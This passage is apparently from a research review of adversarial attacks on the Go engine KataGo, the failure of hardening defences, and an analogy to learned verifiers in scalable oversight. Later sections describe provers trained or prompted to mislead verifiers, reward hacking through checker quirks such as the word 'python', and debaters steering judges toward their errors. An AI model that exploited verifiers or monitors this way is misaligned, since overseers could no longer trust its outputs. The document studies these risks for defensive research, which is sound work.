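The hardening therefore took 4,392 GPU-days beyond the two starting networks, about a fifth of the compute used to train base-victim. Almost all of the hardening compute went into finding attacks.

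Tseng and colleagues put a9's compute at 26% of v9's, or 7,337 GPU-days against 28,296. The 7,337 consists of 2,223 for the original adversary and 5,114 for the nine attack rounds. Both totals include the compute for a0 to a8. Training a9 took 1,005 GPU-days for someone who already had a8, or 3.6% of v9's total. The 26% figure understates the work for an attacker starting with only base-victim, who would also need the victims v1 to v8 to train against.

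The validation adversaries are easier to interpret. Their total compute was 5% and 9% of v9's, and neither used anything from the nine rounds except v9 itself.

### The price in ordinary strength

Hardening made every victim in the sequence slightly weaker than base-victim at ordinary Go. At 4,096 visits, v9 rates about 107 Elo points below base-victim, which won 66% of the games between them, close to the roughly 65% the ratings imply.

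Training on the adversary may not be the only cause of the loss. To keep the implementation simple, Tseng and colleagues used a single set of rules and switched off several features of KataGo's normal self-play, including handicap games and varied komi. A run with the same settings but no adversary would show how much of the loss comes from the defence, but they do not report one. The loss is small next to v9's lead over human players, and a developer who cared about worst-case play would probably accept it if the engine became robust.

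### Attacks that carry over between defences

The team also tested whether an attack on one hardened engine works on another. The December 2023 KataGo network, dec23-victim, has a different convolutional design from v9 and learned about rings from seeded positions. The a9 adversary had never trained against it but won 66% of games at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096. Both defences therefore left some of the same weaknesses unfixed.

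The attacks transferred poorly in the opposite direction. The continuous-adversary won 65% of games against dec23-victim at 4,096 visits but 5% against v9. Resistance to it grew steadily from base-victim to v4 and then stopped improving. The atari-adversary won 4% of games against dec23-victim at 256 visits.

This comparison can't show whether whole games against a series of adversaries protect an engine more broadly than seeded positions do, because the share of games devoted to attacks was also dozens of times larger for v9. Continuous-adversary also relies on nearly the same inside shape in every game, and such a narrow attack might fail against most engines that have learned anything about rings. A fairer comparison would train several new adversaries against each engine with the same compute, then test each adversary against the other engine.

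## Patched or robust

Every hardened KataGo network the researchers attacked could beat the original ring adversary, but each lost a large share of games to a new adversary. Whether such a network is partly robust or only patched depends on what robustness means for a Go engine. A common test for an image classifier is whether its answer stays the same after any small change to the pixels. This test has no obvious equivalent in Go, because a single stone can decide a game. Tseng and colleagues propose three definitions. Inference-compute robustness measures how fast an engine's results against an adversary improve as the engine searches more. Base-victim does poorly on this measure, since it lost 97% of its games to the original adversary at 4,096 visits and still lost 72% at ten million. Human robustness concerns the kind of mistake an engine makes. Training-compute robustness concerns how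 much compute it takes to produce an opponent that exploits the engine.

### Mistakes that a human would avoid

Suppose an all-knowing observer watches an engine play and can hand some of its decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The engine is human-robust in a given environment if the observer can never find a point at which that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better outcome than the engine would alone. In Go, the environment is the set of opponents the engine might face, and a substantially better outcome is a win instead of a loss.

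"Ordinary skill" comes from patent law, where it describes someone with normal knowledge of a field who is not a genius. A researcher could set a higher bar by choosing a professional or a world champion. The observer picks the moment so that the person doesn't have to guess where in a 250-move game the engine will go wrong. "Consistently" excludes lucky guesses, and "intentionally" excludes good moves played for bad reasons. For example, some beginners rush to capture stones that could never escape. This habit wastes moves in normal play, but it might well defeat atari-adversary, whose trap fails if the victim captures one of the many stones left in atari.

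The definition specifies an environment because no practical machine could satisfy it in every environment. Tseng and colleagues imagine an opponent that plays far better than the engine but resigns as soon as it detects a human taking over. The human always does better than the engine against that opponent, however good the engine is.

An engine can be human-robust and still lose to a much stronger program, since an amateur playing in its place would not help. Tseng and colleagues conclude that none of their engines meets even the weakest version of the standard, because the engines let rings die in won positions where an amateur would capture the group inside the ring, decline to offer the two stones, or avoid filling the ring's own liberties.

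They do not report a trial in which amateurs take over from KataGo, which would be the direct test. It would be easy to run, and the result isn't quite certain. In one of the transformer's losses, the engine captured the inside group and still lost the ring. Being asked to take over also hints that something is wrong, so a fair trial would include positions where nothing is wrong.

### The cost of producing a winning opponent

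Suppose an engine $\pi$ uses a fixed amount of computing $I$ per move. Its training-compute robustness at level $p$ is the least compute that suffices to train an adversary that beats $\pi$ in at least a fraction $1-p$ of games, while using no more than $I$ per move itself:

$$R_p(\pi)=\min_{\tau\in\mathcal T}\ \{\,C(\tau)\;:\;\Pr[\pi_\tau\text{ beats }\pi]\ \ge\ 1-p\,\}$$

Here $\tau$ is a scheme for training an adversary, $\pi_\tau$ is the adversary it produces and $C(\tau)$ is the training cost. The set $\mathcal T$ contains every training scheme under consideration, and these can differ in algorithm, settings and starting network. At level 0.25, for example, the adversary must win 75% of games.

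This definition limits how much computing an adversary can use per move. Only about 300 of an adversary's 600 visits run the victim's large network, which is within the budget of a victim with 512 visits but not one with 16. Wins against victims that barely search therefore don't count.

An experiment can only give an upper bound on the minimum compute needed to reach a given win rate against an engine. For a 50% win rate against v9 at 4,096 visits, one upper bound is the 28,296 GPU-days that produced v9, since any engine wins half its games against itself. Base-victim took 21,681 GPU-days and beats v9 in 66% of games, which lowers the bound. The a9 adversary lowers it again, to 7,337 GPU-days. These results don't rule out a cleverer attacker that needs only 700 GPU-days.

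Failed attacks don't establish a lower bound on the compute needed to train a successful adversary. The two validation adversaries won at most 5% of games against v9 at this setting, which shows that two training schemes didn't work at the compute they used. A lower bound would require showing that every scheme in $\mathcal T$ fails below some amount of compute, and $\mathcal T$ is far too large for that. The published adversaries also cover little of $\mathcal T$, since all those trained against hardened KataGo networks used victim-play with the same kind of search.

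In small games researchers can avoid this problem. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) measures exploitability, which is how much an opponent gains by switching to the best possible reply to a fixed strategy. For example, if someone plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins an average of a quarter of a point per game. When a game is small enough, linear programming can find the exact best reply, so an exploitability of zero proves that no opponent can exploit the strategy. On a full-size Go board, a trained adversary gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

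KataGo's developer considers 8 by 8 Go tentatively solved, though not rigorously. Tseng and colleagues advise against using very small boards for robustness research, because an engine can be robust there simply by playing almost perfectly, which it could not do in a more complex task. They recommend boards of at least 13 by 13.

### Three tests a defence can pass

A defence may stop the old adversary, new variants of the same attack, or a different kind of attack. The table sorts the defences by which of these they stop.

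| Defence | Old adversary | New variant of the same attack | Different kind of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded rule against early passing | stops it | none found | fails (rings) |
| Seeded positions, December 2023 | stops the original ring adversary | fails | fails at 512 visits (gift) |
| Seeded positions, May 2024 | stops it | fails | not tested |
| Nine rounds (v9) | stops it, with occasional losses | fails | none found |
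| Transformer | mostly stops it | fails | not tested |
| Mixed network of Ju and colleagues | stops it in most games | not tested | not tested |

Unlike the other defences, the passing rule covers variants that nobody has tried, because it forbids the move on which the passing attack depends. No one has found a comparable rule for rings, because the engine's mistake there is misjudging a group, not playing a particular type of move. Every defence against rings has failed as soon as someone trained a ring adversary against it.

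There is little evidence about other kinds of attack, and "none found" in the last column is weak evidence that none exist. Adversary training refines whatever first works, so most runs will end in ring attacks while rings remain exploitable. The researchers started atari-adversary from the early snapshot that had led to the gift attack, and it still developed a ring attack against v9. The last column will be informative only if a future defence eliminates the ring weakness, because new adversaries would then have to find other attacks.

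Whether an attack is a variant or a different kind of attack is also partly a matter of judgement. Atari-adversary captures a ring, so it counts as a variant here. But the victim's fatal mistake is to connect a bamboo joint and fill a liberty, which has little in common with failing to capture an inside group in time.

### The case for "only patched"

A person who can beat one ring attack can almost certainly beat them all. Tseng and colleagues describe the attacks as consistent enough that it is easy to teach novices the defence. The victims in the nine rounds did not generalise this way, despite receiving vastly more examples.

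This is the strongest reason to call the defences patches. If v9 had learned to recognise rings in general, the shape inside the ring should have mattered little. Training must have improved something narrower, such as its evaluation of the particular shapes in its training games and similar ones.

The comparison with people is a little unfair, though, because a novice is given an explanation and already knows that liberties can be counted, whereas a network learns only from positions and results. "Patched" is a reasonable description of the outcome, but the patches extend somewhat beyond the training examples. Successive victims up to v4 became better at resisting continuous-adversary, which none of them had faced in training.

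### Objections and what the data say

Attack games made up only a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's self-play, in a training run devoted mainly to ordinary strength. The researchers raised the share to roughly 10% for v9, which still lost to a9. Adding more of the same data probably isn't the answer, since ordinary play often deteriorated sharply in their trial runs once attack data reached 20%. But v9's attack games came from only nine adversaries, each of which mostly repeated one strategy. The experiment didn't test whether a similar amount of data from hundreds of different attackers would work.

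It is partly true that the attacks became narrower and took more compute to train. In the first two rounds of iterated training, the adversary reached victims with 1,024 visits after 238 and 439 GPU-days, while the round 9 adversary, a9, took 1,005 GPU-days to reach 512 visits. Some of that increase comes from stricter training conditions in round 9, when the researchers raised the win rate needed to advance at higher visits from 75% to 90% and switched the victim to its stronger match settings.

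The narrowness of an attack is a less reliable sign of progress. Continuous-adversary's nearly constant inside shape suggested that dec23-victim had few weaknesses left. But big-adversary, which had trained only against a later network, won 35% of games against dec23-victim at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for continuous-adversary. Dec23-victim had been vulnerable to a broader and easier attack all along, so the narrow shape reflected what one training run happened to find.

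Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, had a similar experience when he copied the attacks by hand against dec23-victim. He needed more than 20 attempts to make the continuous attack work at 512 visits, but he won with the big ring on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits. He mainly struggled to keep the inside group large without letting the victim invade it or connect the ring to its other stones.

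**Learning to beat a fixed attack takes relatively little compute.** On average, a victim in the nine rounds took about 31 GPU-days to learn to beat its adversary. Tseng and colleagues take this as a sign that training on a large enough collection of attacks might fully defend a Go engine. Collecting the attacks took far more compute, an average of 568 GPU-days per round. The main features that David Wu lists for ring fights give 54 combinations. If each needed its own round, the attacks alone would take about 30,700 GPU-days, more than the entire training of base-victim.

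That estimate could be far too high, because KataGo may already handle many of the combinations and each repair may cover several. It could also be too low, because the 54 combinations leave out differences in ring size, ko fights and liberties, which Wu also lists. Still, the estimate suggests that the result depends on how many combinations each repair covers. If each repair covers only one, the defender needs attacks that take much less compute to produce in order to keep making repairs.

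Nine rounds is a small number, especially since three of the attack rounds stalled. However, the victims' resistance to continuous-adversary stopped improving after round 4, and it should have kept growing if additional rounds were teaching them about rings in general. This plateau comes from a single sequence of runs against one outside adversary, so it makes success after 30 rounds less likely but doesn't rule it out.

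### How much the attacker's advantages matter

The experiments favour the attacker because the victim stays frozen while the adversary trains, the adversary can query the victim's network without limit, and most adversaries start from a network that can already carry out a successful attack.

One run partly tested whether an adversary needs a frozen victim, which seems like its largest advantage. Continuous-adversary trained against 17 successive KataGo networks, covering about 1.2 billion steps of KataGo's training, during which KataGo's self-play included seeded rings. The adversary kept up with the changing networks, then went on beating new releases without further training while KataGo trained for nearly another billion steps. In February 2024, Wu added positions from the adversary's games to KataGo's training, and the adversary's win rate fell quickly.

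A victim that keeps training is therefore not much safer than a frozen one, but learning from the attack itself did help. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the victim while an adversary is trying to exploit it. Victims learned to beat each adversary with about one-eighteenth of the compute used to train it, so a learning victim could in principle remove each weakness while the attacker was still refining the attack. Tseng and colleagues also cite work by Chen, Carlini and Wagner on stateful detection, in which the defender records queries and looks for the pattern of an attack in progress.

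This works only if the defender sees the games. Anyone can download KataGo and train against a private copy, so its developers would first learn of an attack when someone used it. The attacker might play only a few games, although Wu's method of starting self-play from the attack positions can generate many more from them. An attacker could also play games designed to teach bad habits to a victim that trains on strangers' games. Nobody seems to have tested any of this in Go.

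For an engine that runs only on its owner's servers, a limit on queries would help more. The original adversary trained on about a million games, which required billions of evaluations by the victim's network, and an operator would notice that many queries. But the attacker can practise on an open engine first. The a9 adversary, which had not trained against dec23-victim, won 36% of games against it at 4,096 visits, and Wang and colleagues report that human experts can consistently beat many superhuman engines with the ring strategy.

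Pelrine's attempts suggest which attacks depend on many queries. He studied the game records beforehand and had no computer help during play. Ring attacks still worked for him, but the gift attack succeeded only when the victim had 1 visit and failed repeatedly at 256 and 512. He could easily provoke the mistake but struggled to keep the game close enough for it to matter. He thinks the attack failed at higher visits because the victim must search the losing move enough to favor it but not enough to find the reply. Gift-adversary can balance the whole board to produce this result, perhaps because it can consult the victim's network at every move. A ring attack doesn't require that precision because the danger lies many moves ahead.

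The main caveat to the results at high search is that every adversary that wins often against a hardened network at 4,096 visits was warm-started from a network that had already learned to capture rings. The two adversaries that began from the early snapshot, gift-adversary and atari-adversary, win mainly at lower visits. An attacker with no knowledge of rings might fail against v9 at 4,096 visits. Because the ring attack is public, this matters mainly for newly discovered weaknesses. A developer who repaired one before anyone published it might get more protection than KataGo did.

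A warm start doesn't guarantee success either. Stall-adversary started from the finished ring adversary and still failed against v9 at high visits, while big-adversary, which also had a late starting point and a similarly simple training schedule, succeeded against may24-victim. Tseng and colleagues could not find one explanation for both results.

### Remedies that nobody has tried in Go

The researchers tested three defences and proposed several more. No published experiment appears to have tested any of the proposals below on a strong full-size Go engine, so the arguments about them rest on work in other games and on inferences from the Go results.

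The most direct proposal is to find more varied attacks with less compute. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one possible model, MADRID, which searches for situations where an agent fails, and does so without training an opponent. The paper contrasts this with the compute-heavy training behind the KataGo attack. MADRID uses quality-diversity search, which keeps the best example found so far in each of many categories and alters the stored examples to make new candidates. For Go, the categories could be Wu's features of ring fights, and the program could alter a few stones at a time and keep the positions that the network misjudges most.

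This would produce the variety that adversary training lacks, but the program needs the right answer, and KataGo's search can be wrong about a ring until the capture is close. The program would also find positions that no opponent could bring about, and training on those might waste effort. Starting from rings in real games and working backwards from the capture would reduce both problems.

In relaxed adversarial training, an idea that Tseng and colleagues take from Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger, the adversary only has to describe a type of situation in which the model would fail, rather than find a complete attack. Training then penalises the model for being likely to fail there. In Go, the description might be "a large ring with few liberties", without any sequence of moves leading to it. It is hard to compute the penalty for a whole class of positions without listing them.

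Latent adversarial training is more concrete. An attacker changes the numbers the network computes as it evaluates a position, and the network trains to give the right answer anyway. For example, a small change might make KataGo overrate a ring that it had correctly judged was about to die, and training would push it to resist that change. A training step needs no new games, so it should take far less compute than victim-play. *Beyond the Board* calls the method a promising next step. It would help only if the internal changes resemble the errors that real rings cause, and testing that would require training a new adversary against the retrained network.

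Population methods replace the single opponent with a collection. The best known is PSRO (policy-space response oracles), which repeats a short cycle:

1. Play all the strategies in the collection against each other and record the results.
2. Calculate the mixture of them that is hardest to exploit using only strategies in the collection.
3. Train a new strategy to beat that mixture, and add it.

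In rock, paper, scissors, a collection of strategies that starts with rock adds paper, then scissors. The best mixture is then one-third of each, which no new strategy can beat. A learner that only answered its latest opponent would cycle through the three forever. *Energy as a Concealable State in Adversarial UAV Patrolling* (2026) makes the same point about independent learners in zero-sum games, and notes that methods that average over past strategies move towards an equilibrium instead.

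A mixture of engines would weaken specialised attacks. Gift-adversary wins 91% of games against dec23-victim at 512 visits but none against base-victim, so an engine that chose between the two at random before each game would lose only about 45% of games to it. Ring attacks transfer between victims much better. Since a9 beats every victim from v1 to v9 at 4,096 visits, choosing among them at random would achieve little. The mixture would need engines that evaluate rings differently, which PSRO doesn't guarantee. Each new engine would also require a training run that uses as much compute as the attacks described above.

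Researchers are trying to make the method more efficient. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) aims to reduce the play required, and *Virtual Double Oracle* (2026) aims for faster convergence. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) develops the method for the class of games that includes Go.

A much smaller game shows the pattern that PSRO would have to overcome. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) uses a similar cycle, alternately adding attacker strategies and adjusting which parts of a 200-point map the players can see. New attackers captured flags in rounds 1 and 3, and the adjusted defence stopped all captures in rounds 2 and 4. The defence failed to adapt completely in round 6, but stopped all captures again in round 7. The results suggest that each defence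 was highly specialised to the attackers already in the collection. The case study covers only one map, but the pattern looks much like KataGo's history.

Equilibrium methods try to reach an unexploitable strategy directly. DeepNash, a program for the hidden-information board game Stratego, changes the rewards in self-play to penalize each player for moving away from a reference strategy. Learning then settles on a strategy instead of cycling, and the program updates the reference and repeats. Tseng and colleagues note that Stratego's game tree is 10^175 times larger than Go's, so size alone shouldn't prevent someone from trying this in Go.

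It is less clear that KataGo's problem is training that goes in circles, since its networks keep getting stronger and the error lies in positions that self-play rarely reaches. An exact equilibrium strategy would handle those positions because it holds up against every opponent, but an approximate one learned from sampled games could make the same error. DeepNash's method might help by keeping play more varied, so that ring-shaped groups appear more often in training.

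A first test of PSRO or a DeepNash-style method could use less compute than training KataGo did. The small convolutional network trained for comparison with the transformer took 121 GPU-days and still became vulnerable to rings. Someone could train a network of the same size with one of these methods, then train new adversaries against both networks with equal compute. Success at that scale would not show that a superhuman engine would be robust, but failure would be a reason to try other methods.

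## Does the argument carry over to verifiers of arguments?

A learned verifier is a model trained to read an argument, proof or solution and accept or reject it. Developers use learned verifiers when the work is too hard or too plentiful for people to check. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses "scalable oversight" to mean the wider problem of rewarding good behaviour that humans cannot judge efficiently. Training often uses the verifier's verdicts as rewards for a second model, the prover, which learns to write whatever the verifier accepts.

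In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research non-profit FAR.AI, which employed several of the Go researchers, compared this arrangement to the Go attacks. The parts correspond as follows.

| Attack on KataGo | Training against a verifier |
|---|---|
| value network, which estimates who will win | verifier, which estimates whether an argument is sound |
| board position | written argument |
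| adversary, trained on wins against a frozen victim | prover, trained on acceptances by a fixed verifier |
| lost game | accepted false argument |
| more visits per move | more computing per verdict, such as several readings |

The analogy with Go is imperfect in two ways. KataGo had to build the ring itself over more than a hundred moves, and its error had to survive search at each move. A prover writes the whole argument and the verifier only has to be wrong once, so the verifier looks easier to attack. But the Go adversary was too weak to win except through KataGo's mistakes, whereas a prover can also earn reward with sound arguments. Training should push the prover towards false arguments mainly where they are easier to find than sound ones, which means on problems it cannot solve.

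FAR.AI's post rates the risk by the prover's ability and incentive to exploit the verifier. It rates the incentive high and the ability medium, both for training on a learned reward model and for debate, where two models argue before a judge. It rates the ability low for tools that developers use only to audit a finished model, because the model can't learn to exploit them by trial and error. FAR.AI calls these ratings subjective.

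### Go as the easy case

The argument from Go to verifiers has four steps:

1. Go favours the defender.
2. Hardening failed there anyway.
3. Verifiers of arguments lack Go's advantages.
4. So hardening a verifier will probably produce only a patch.

Tseng and colleagues argue for the first two and conclude that robustness in open-ended applications "will likely be even more challenging". They write about AI systems in general, not verifiers. Their inference depends on Go being easier in the ways that matter, and they give four reasons to think it is.

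It is broadly true that Go engines far exceed human ability in ordinary play, while language and vision models struggle to pass it, although the July 2026 handicap match suggests that the engines' lead over the best human is only two or three stones. It is less clear that strength protects an engine. The transformer and the small convolutional network both lost more often to the ring adversary as they improved. FAR.AI expected search to make engines harder to exploit, but it helped only slowly, and the original adversary still won 72% of its games against base-victim at ten million visits. If strength gives little protection, then the engines' strength did not make Go a much easier case, and being weaker than a Go engine puts a verifier at little disadvantage.

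Verifiers do seem to be weaker for now, at least on hard proofs. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* that checking such proofs still relies mainly on experts. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of research-level theorems in computer science, gives a more encouraging result. It accepts a proof if at least two of three GPT-5.5 voters pass it, and an author who reviewed ten accepted proofs found all ten correct. With a sample that small, up to about a quarter of accepted proofs could still be wrong. The provers also weren't trained to fool the voters, so the result only shows how well the voters handle ordinary provers, and KataGo was also strong against ordinary opponents.

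**A Go adversary has at most 362 legal moves per turn**, counting the pass, whereas a prover can write anything. But a game of 250 moves with about 250 options each allows some 10^600 sequences, far too many to train on one by one. The hardened engines failed because they did not generalise from one inside shape to another. Arguments probably contain more kinds of error than Go positions do, though nobody has counted them. A developer can narrow the range by requiring a fixed format or a formal language.

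A perfect Go player can't be exploited, so ordinary strength and worst-case robustness don't fundamentally conflict. In practice, though, the hardened v9 was slightly weaker than base-victim. There is also no fundamental conflict for verifiers when an argument is definitely sound or unsound, since a verifier that accepted exactly the sound ones would be best against every prover.

The conflict appears when a verifier cannot follow the argument and relies on outward signs. Suppose half of all arguments are carefully formatted and half are sloppy, and that 90% of the careful ones and 40% of the sloppy ones are sound. A verifier that accepts only the careful ones is right 75% of the time, while one that ignores the format and accepts everything is right 65% of the time. The first policy is better on ordinary arguments, but a prover can learn careful formatting without learning to reason. FAR.AI's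 post reports a real drop in accuracy of this kind from image classification, where one defence lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures of faces from 99.43% to 94%.

**The target was known.** Researchers could describe the ring attack exactly and teach novices to beat it, which should have made it easy to remove. This is the most telling of the four reasons, because the defences still failed to remove the attack. However, the second step covers only a handful of defences, which were trained with little variety, and doesn't show whether untried remedies would work.

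### Where verifiers are worse off

Every finished Go game has a score, so when an adversary wins, KataGo's value output gets a signal it can learn from. This helps explain why the victims in the nine rounds learned to beat each adversary with so little compute. An accepted false argument produces no such signal. If nobody notices that it is false, the training data records a success, and the verifier may learn to accept more arguments like it. Two copies of KataGo make a similar mistake when both evaluate a ring as safe, but an outside opponent can expose the error by capturing the ring.

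Someone therefore has to supply the truth, usually human labellers. Even an amateur can save the ring that KataGo loses, but people may well share a verifier's blind spots. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors in oversight. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that many alignment research tasks have no clear criteria and that human judgement on them is systematically flawed. A verifier trained on such judgements would learn the flaws, and further training with the same labellers would not remove them.

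Even measuring the error rate becomes difficult. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post on UK AISI's work on debate, assumes that human judges are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions. A commenter asked how anyone could check this without knowing the right answers. One suggestion was to give a sample of questions to larger teams with more time and expertise. Another was to raise the assumed error rate until the system stops being useful, then lower it a little, but this chooses the rate by what keeps the system useful, not by what is safe.

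### Where verifiers are better off

A Go engine has to answer every legal move with one of its own, but the people who run a verifier can change the rules of the interaction, including in ways that had no counterpart in the Go experiments.

The clearest case is an exact checker such as Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from its rules. According to *Odds Law* (2026), such a checker, unlike a learned reward model, has a bounded chance of accepting something false no matter how the prover was chosen. The closest equivalent in Go was the hard-coded rule against early passing, and there is no such rule for rings. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, points out that the guarantee covers only the formal statement. If a learned model translates the original claim into Lean, a prover can aim for a bad translation instead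 of a bad proof.

Randomised tests can also give exact guarantees. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses a reviewer who repeatedly asks for a detail, checks it, and accepts the claim only after enough checks have passed. It bounds the chance of accepting a false claim, whatever strategy the prover uses, provided each check has a known chance of exposing a falsehood. One example is Freivalds' test for a claimed matrix product, which multiplies both sides by a random vector and compares the results. A wrong product fails the test at least half the time, so it has less than a 1% chance of passing seven independent tests.

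Most written arguments lack this property, because they can contain one bad step among many good ones. Zhang and colleagues also discuss a conference schedule that must meet several requirements, where the reviewer checks one at random. With 20 requirements and a single conflict, each check has a 5% chance of finding the conflict. Reducing the chance of missing it to the same 1% takes 90 random checks, far more work than checking all 20 requirements.

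A reviewer can still ask for smaller steps, which are easier to judge. Search does something similar for KataGo, which usually judges a ring correctly when the capture is a few moves away. But search evaluates the intermediate positions with the same network, so the network's error can persist. The same could happen to a verifier that judges each step with the same learned model. Splitting an argument into steps can also lead a reviewer to reject a sound one. A reviewer who judges each step correctly 98% of the time will accept a sound 20-step argument only 67% of the time. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which judges each saw a single step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their combined verdict was unreliable.

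A verifier can abstain, whereas KataGo cannot decline to move, but abstaining helps if the verifier is unsure when it is wrong. KataGo typically gave itself more than a 99% chance of winning until shortly before it lost the ring, so no reasonable threshold for doubt would have made it abstain. A verifier with errors of that kind would confidently accept the false argument. Zhang and colleagues' protocol rejects by default when the checks run out, which is safer but also rejects more sound arguments.

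Self-play already gave KataGo an opponent, as debate gives the judge an opposing side, but that opponent shared KataGo's blind spot. Two copies of one language model may share blind spots in the same way. In debate, a debater can also point to the flaw and let the judge inspect it, but the debaters can then target the judge's own errors. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* observes that a judge who is rarely wrong on ordinary questions is still unsafe if trained debaters steer towards the questions the judge gets wrong. Similarly, KataGo rarely had a ring in danger until it faced an opponent that lured it into building one in nearly every game.

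The post proposes letting the debater who attacks a claim overwrite the judge's answers on a small fraction of questions, equal to the assumed error rate. The defender then wins only with an argument that holds up wherever those errors fall. The proposal depends on which distribution of questions the rate refers to, and the post leaves that open. The proposal may also be too strict. A commenter worried that the attacker could use every overwrite on the few questions that matter to the case, and so defeat true claims as well. A judge who weighs many pieces of evidence faces a further problem, because several may share one error. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* lists this as a reason why existing debate protocols may not work.

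The Go experiments barely tested limiting the attacker's queries or letting the defender keep learning, though both were possible. Anyone can attack a private copy of KataGo, but a developer who trains a prover against an in-house verifier sees every query and can stop early. The developer can also keep collecting human labels on the prover's latest outputs. The verifier then needs to be right only about what the current prover writes, and its weaknesses require extra labels instead of ruining the training.

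This is probably the best objection to the analogy. Its strength depends on how many labels each repair needs and on whether the labellers can recognise the false arguments. The Go results give some reason for concern about the number of repairs, since nine rounds of adversarial training were not enough. They provide no evidence about the labellers, because the score determines who won each game.

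### One false argument in a hundred

The adversary matters because it can try many arguments and use one that the verifier accepts. Suppose a verifier has an independent 1% chance of accepting each false argument, and a prover may submit 100 of them. The verifier rejects all 100 with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, so it accepts at least one about 63% of the time. How much worse this can get depends on what determines which false arguments the verifier accepts.

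| What decides the error | At least one of 100 accepted | Same, if two of three readings must accept | False arguments accepted after the prover has trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| chance, anew at each reading | 63% | 3% | 1% |
| a fixed quirk of each argument, with no pattern | 63% | 63% | 1% |
| a type of argument that the prover can learn to write | 63% | 63% | up to 100% |

In the last row, 1% of the prover's early false arguments are of a type that the verifier always accepts. Training rewards these arguments, so they become more common. If their share doubled each round, they would make up all of the prover's output after seven rounds. Testing on ordinary arguments before training gives a false-acceptance rate of 1% in every row, so it does not distinguish a harmless verifier from one that the prover will learn to fool completely. *Odds Law* therefore defines a verifier's false-acceptance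 rate under attack as its rate against the worst possible wrong prover, and this rate is 100% in the last row.

The ring error belongs in the last row. According to Wu, the network's shortcut for judging groups almost never fails in natural games, yet the adversary won nearly every game by steering towards positions where it does fail. Wang and colleagues also found that human experts could carry out the attack without a computer's help, which would be impossible if the errors had no pattern.

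Real verifiers probably have a mixture of these errors. Adding more readings or more judges removes only the independent part. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which nine frontier judges provided about as much information as two independent votes.

Even without training, selecting arguments that a verifier accepts can yield many false ones. Suppose a prover keeps submitting arguments until the verifier accepts one, and the verifier accepts every sound argument and 1% of false ones. If half of the prover's attempts are sound, about 1% of the accepted arguments are false. If only 1% are sound, about half of the accepted arguments are false, and allowing more attempts does not improve the ratio. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes the same limit for computer programs that a model rewrites until they pass a set of tests.

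In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues added systematic errors to an otherwise exact checker of arithmetic answers and trained language models on its verdicts. Random errors mostly slowed the training. When the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write code-like text with an arbitrary result, and its true accuracy fell to almost zero. The checker's initial error rate did not reliably predict how well training would go. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but led to worse results.

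In the same experiments, using the exact checker at one training step in ten largely repaired the milder failures. Preventing the collapse required using it at half the steps, and even then the model usually kept the habit that triggered the error and learned to combine it with correct answers. The errors were artificial and the task was simple, so these proportions may not carry over to verifiers of long arguments. But the results suggest that an occasional expert check would be a weak remedy for an error that a prover can reproduce at will.

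### What the analogy supports

The Go results are a good reason to train a new prover against any verifier that someone claims to have hardened. KataGo's May 2024 network would have looked repaired if testing had stopped with the adversaries it had learned from, but a new adversary beat it in most games.

They are also a warning about scores on arguments that nobody optimised against the current verifier, including ordinary benchmarks and attacks already used in hardening. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, makes the same criticism of its own field and suggests scoring a trained policy again with verifiers it never trained against. In Go this would have caught the original adversary, which beat KataGo nearly every time but won only a small share of games against other engines. It might have missed the underlying weakness, since all those engines misjudge rings.

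The analogy does not show that hardened verifiers will fail. FAR.AI cautioned that results in Go may not generalise. The first and third steps of the argument are also weaker than they look, because strength may not have helped KataGo much, and people defending verifiers have exact checkers and human labels that KataGo's defenders lacked. Several well-resourced attempts to train new provers against a hardened verifier would be better evidence about verifiers than results from Go, whether the attempts succeeded or failed.

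## Experiments on hardened verifiers

At least two research groups have hardened a learned verifier, trained a new misleading prover against it, and found that the new prover failed. By contrast, every hardened version of KataGo tested lost to some new adversary. But the new provers received only limited training, and none started from a prover that had beaten an earlier version of the verifier, whereas most of the Go adversaries started from one that had beaten an earlier version of KataGo. Other studies tested their hardened verifiers mainly on attacks chosen in advance.

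### Asking a model to mislead, and training one to

The simplest misleading prover is a language model told to argue for a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the correct answers to a set of difficult science questions and told it to pick a plausible wrong answer and defend it. The verifier was the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, which had not been hardened or warned of the deception. It accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs (6.1%). In another 198 runs, the prover was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and that its defence should stay convincing, and the verifier accepted 18 wrong answers (9.1%). The difference of six runs could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues caution that these rates apply to two particular strategies, not to every adaptive prover.

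A prover trained to mislead can do much better than simple attacks on the same model. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, attacked three leading reward models, which score a response by how much people would prefer it. They took a language model with 8 billion parameters and used reinforcement learning to make it write responses that the target overrates. Nobody labels those responses during training, so a second reward model stands in for the truth. For a prompt $x$ and response $y$, the attacker's reward is

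$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x)\\ R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

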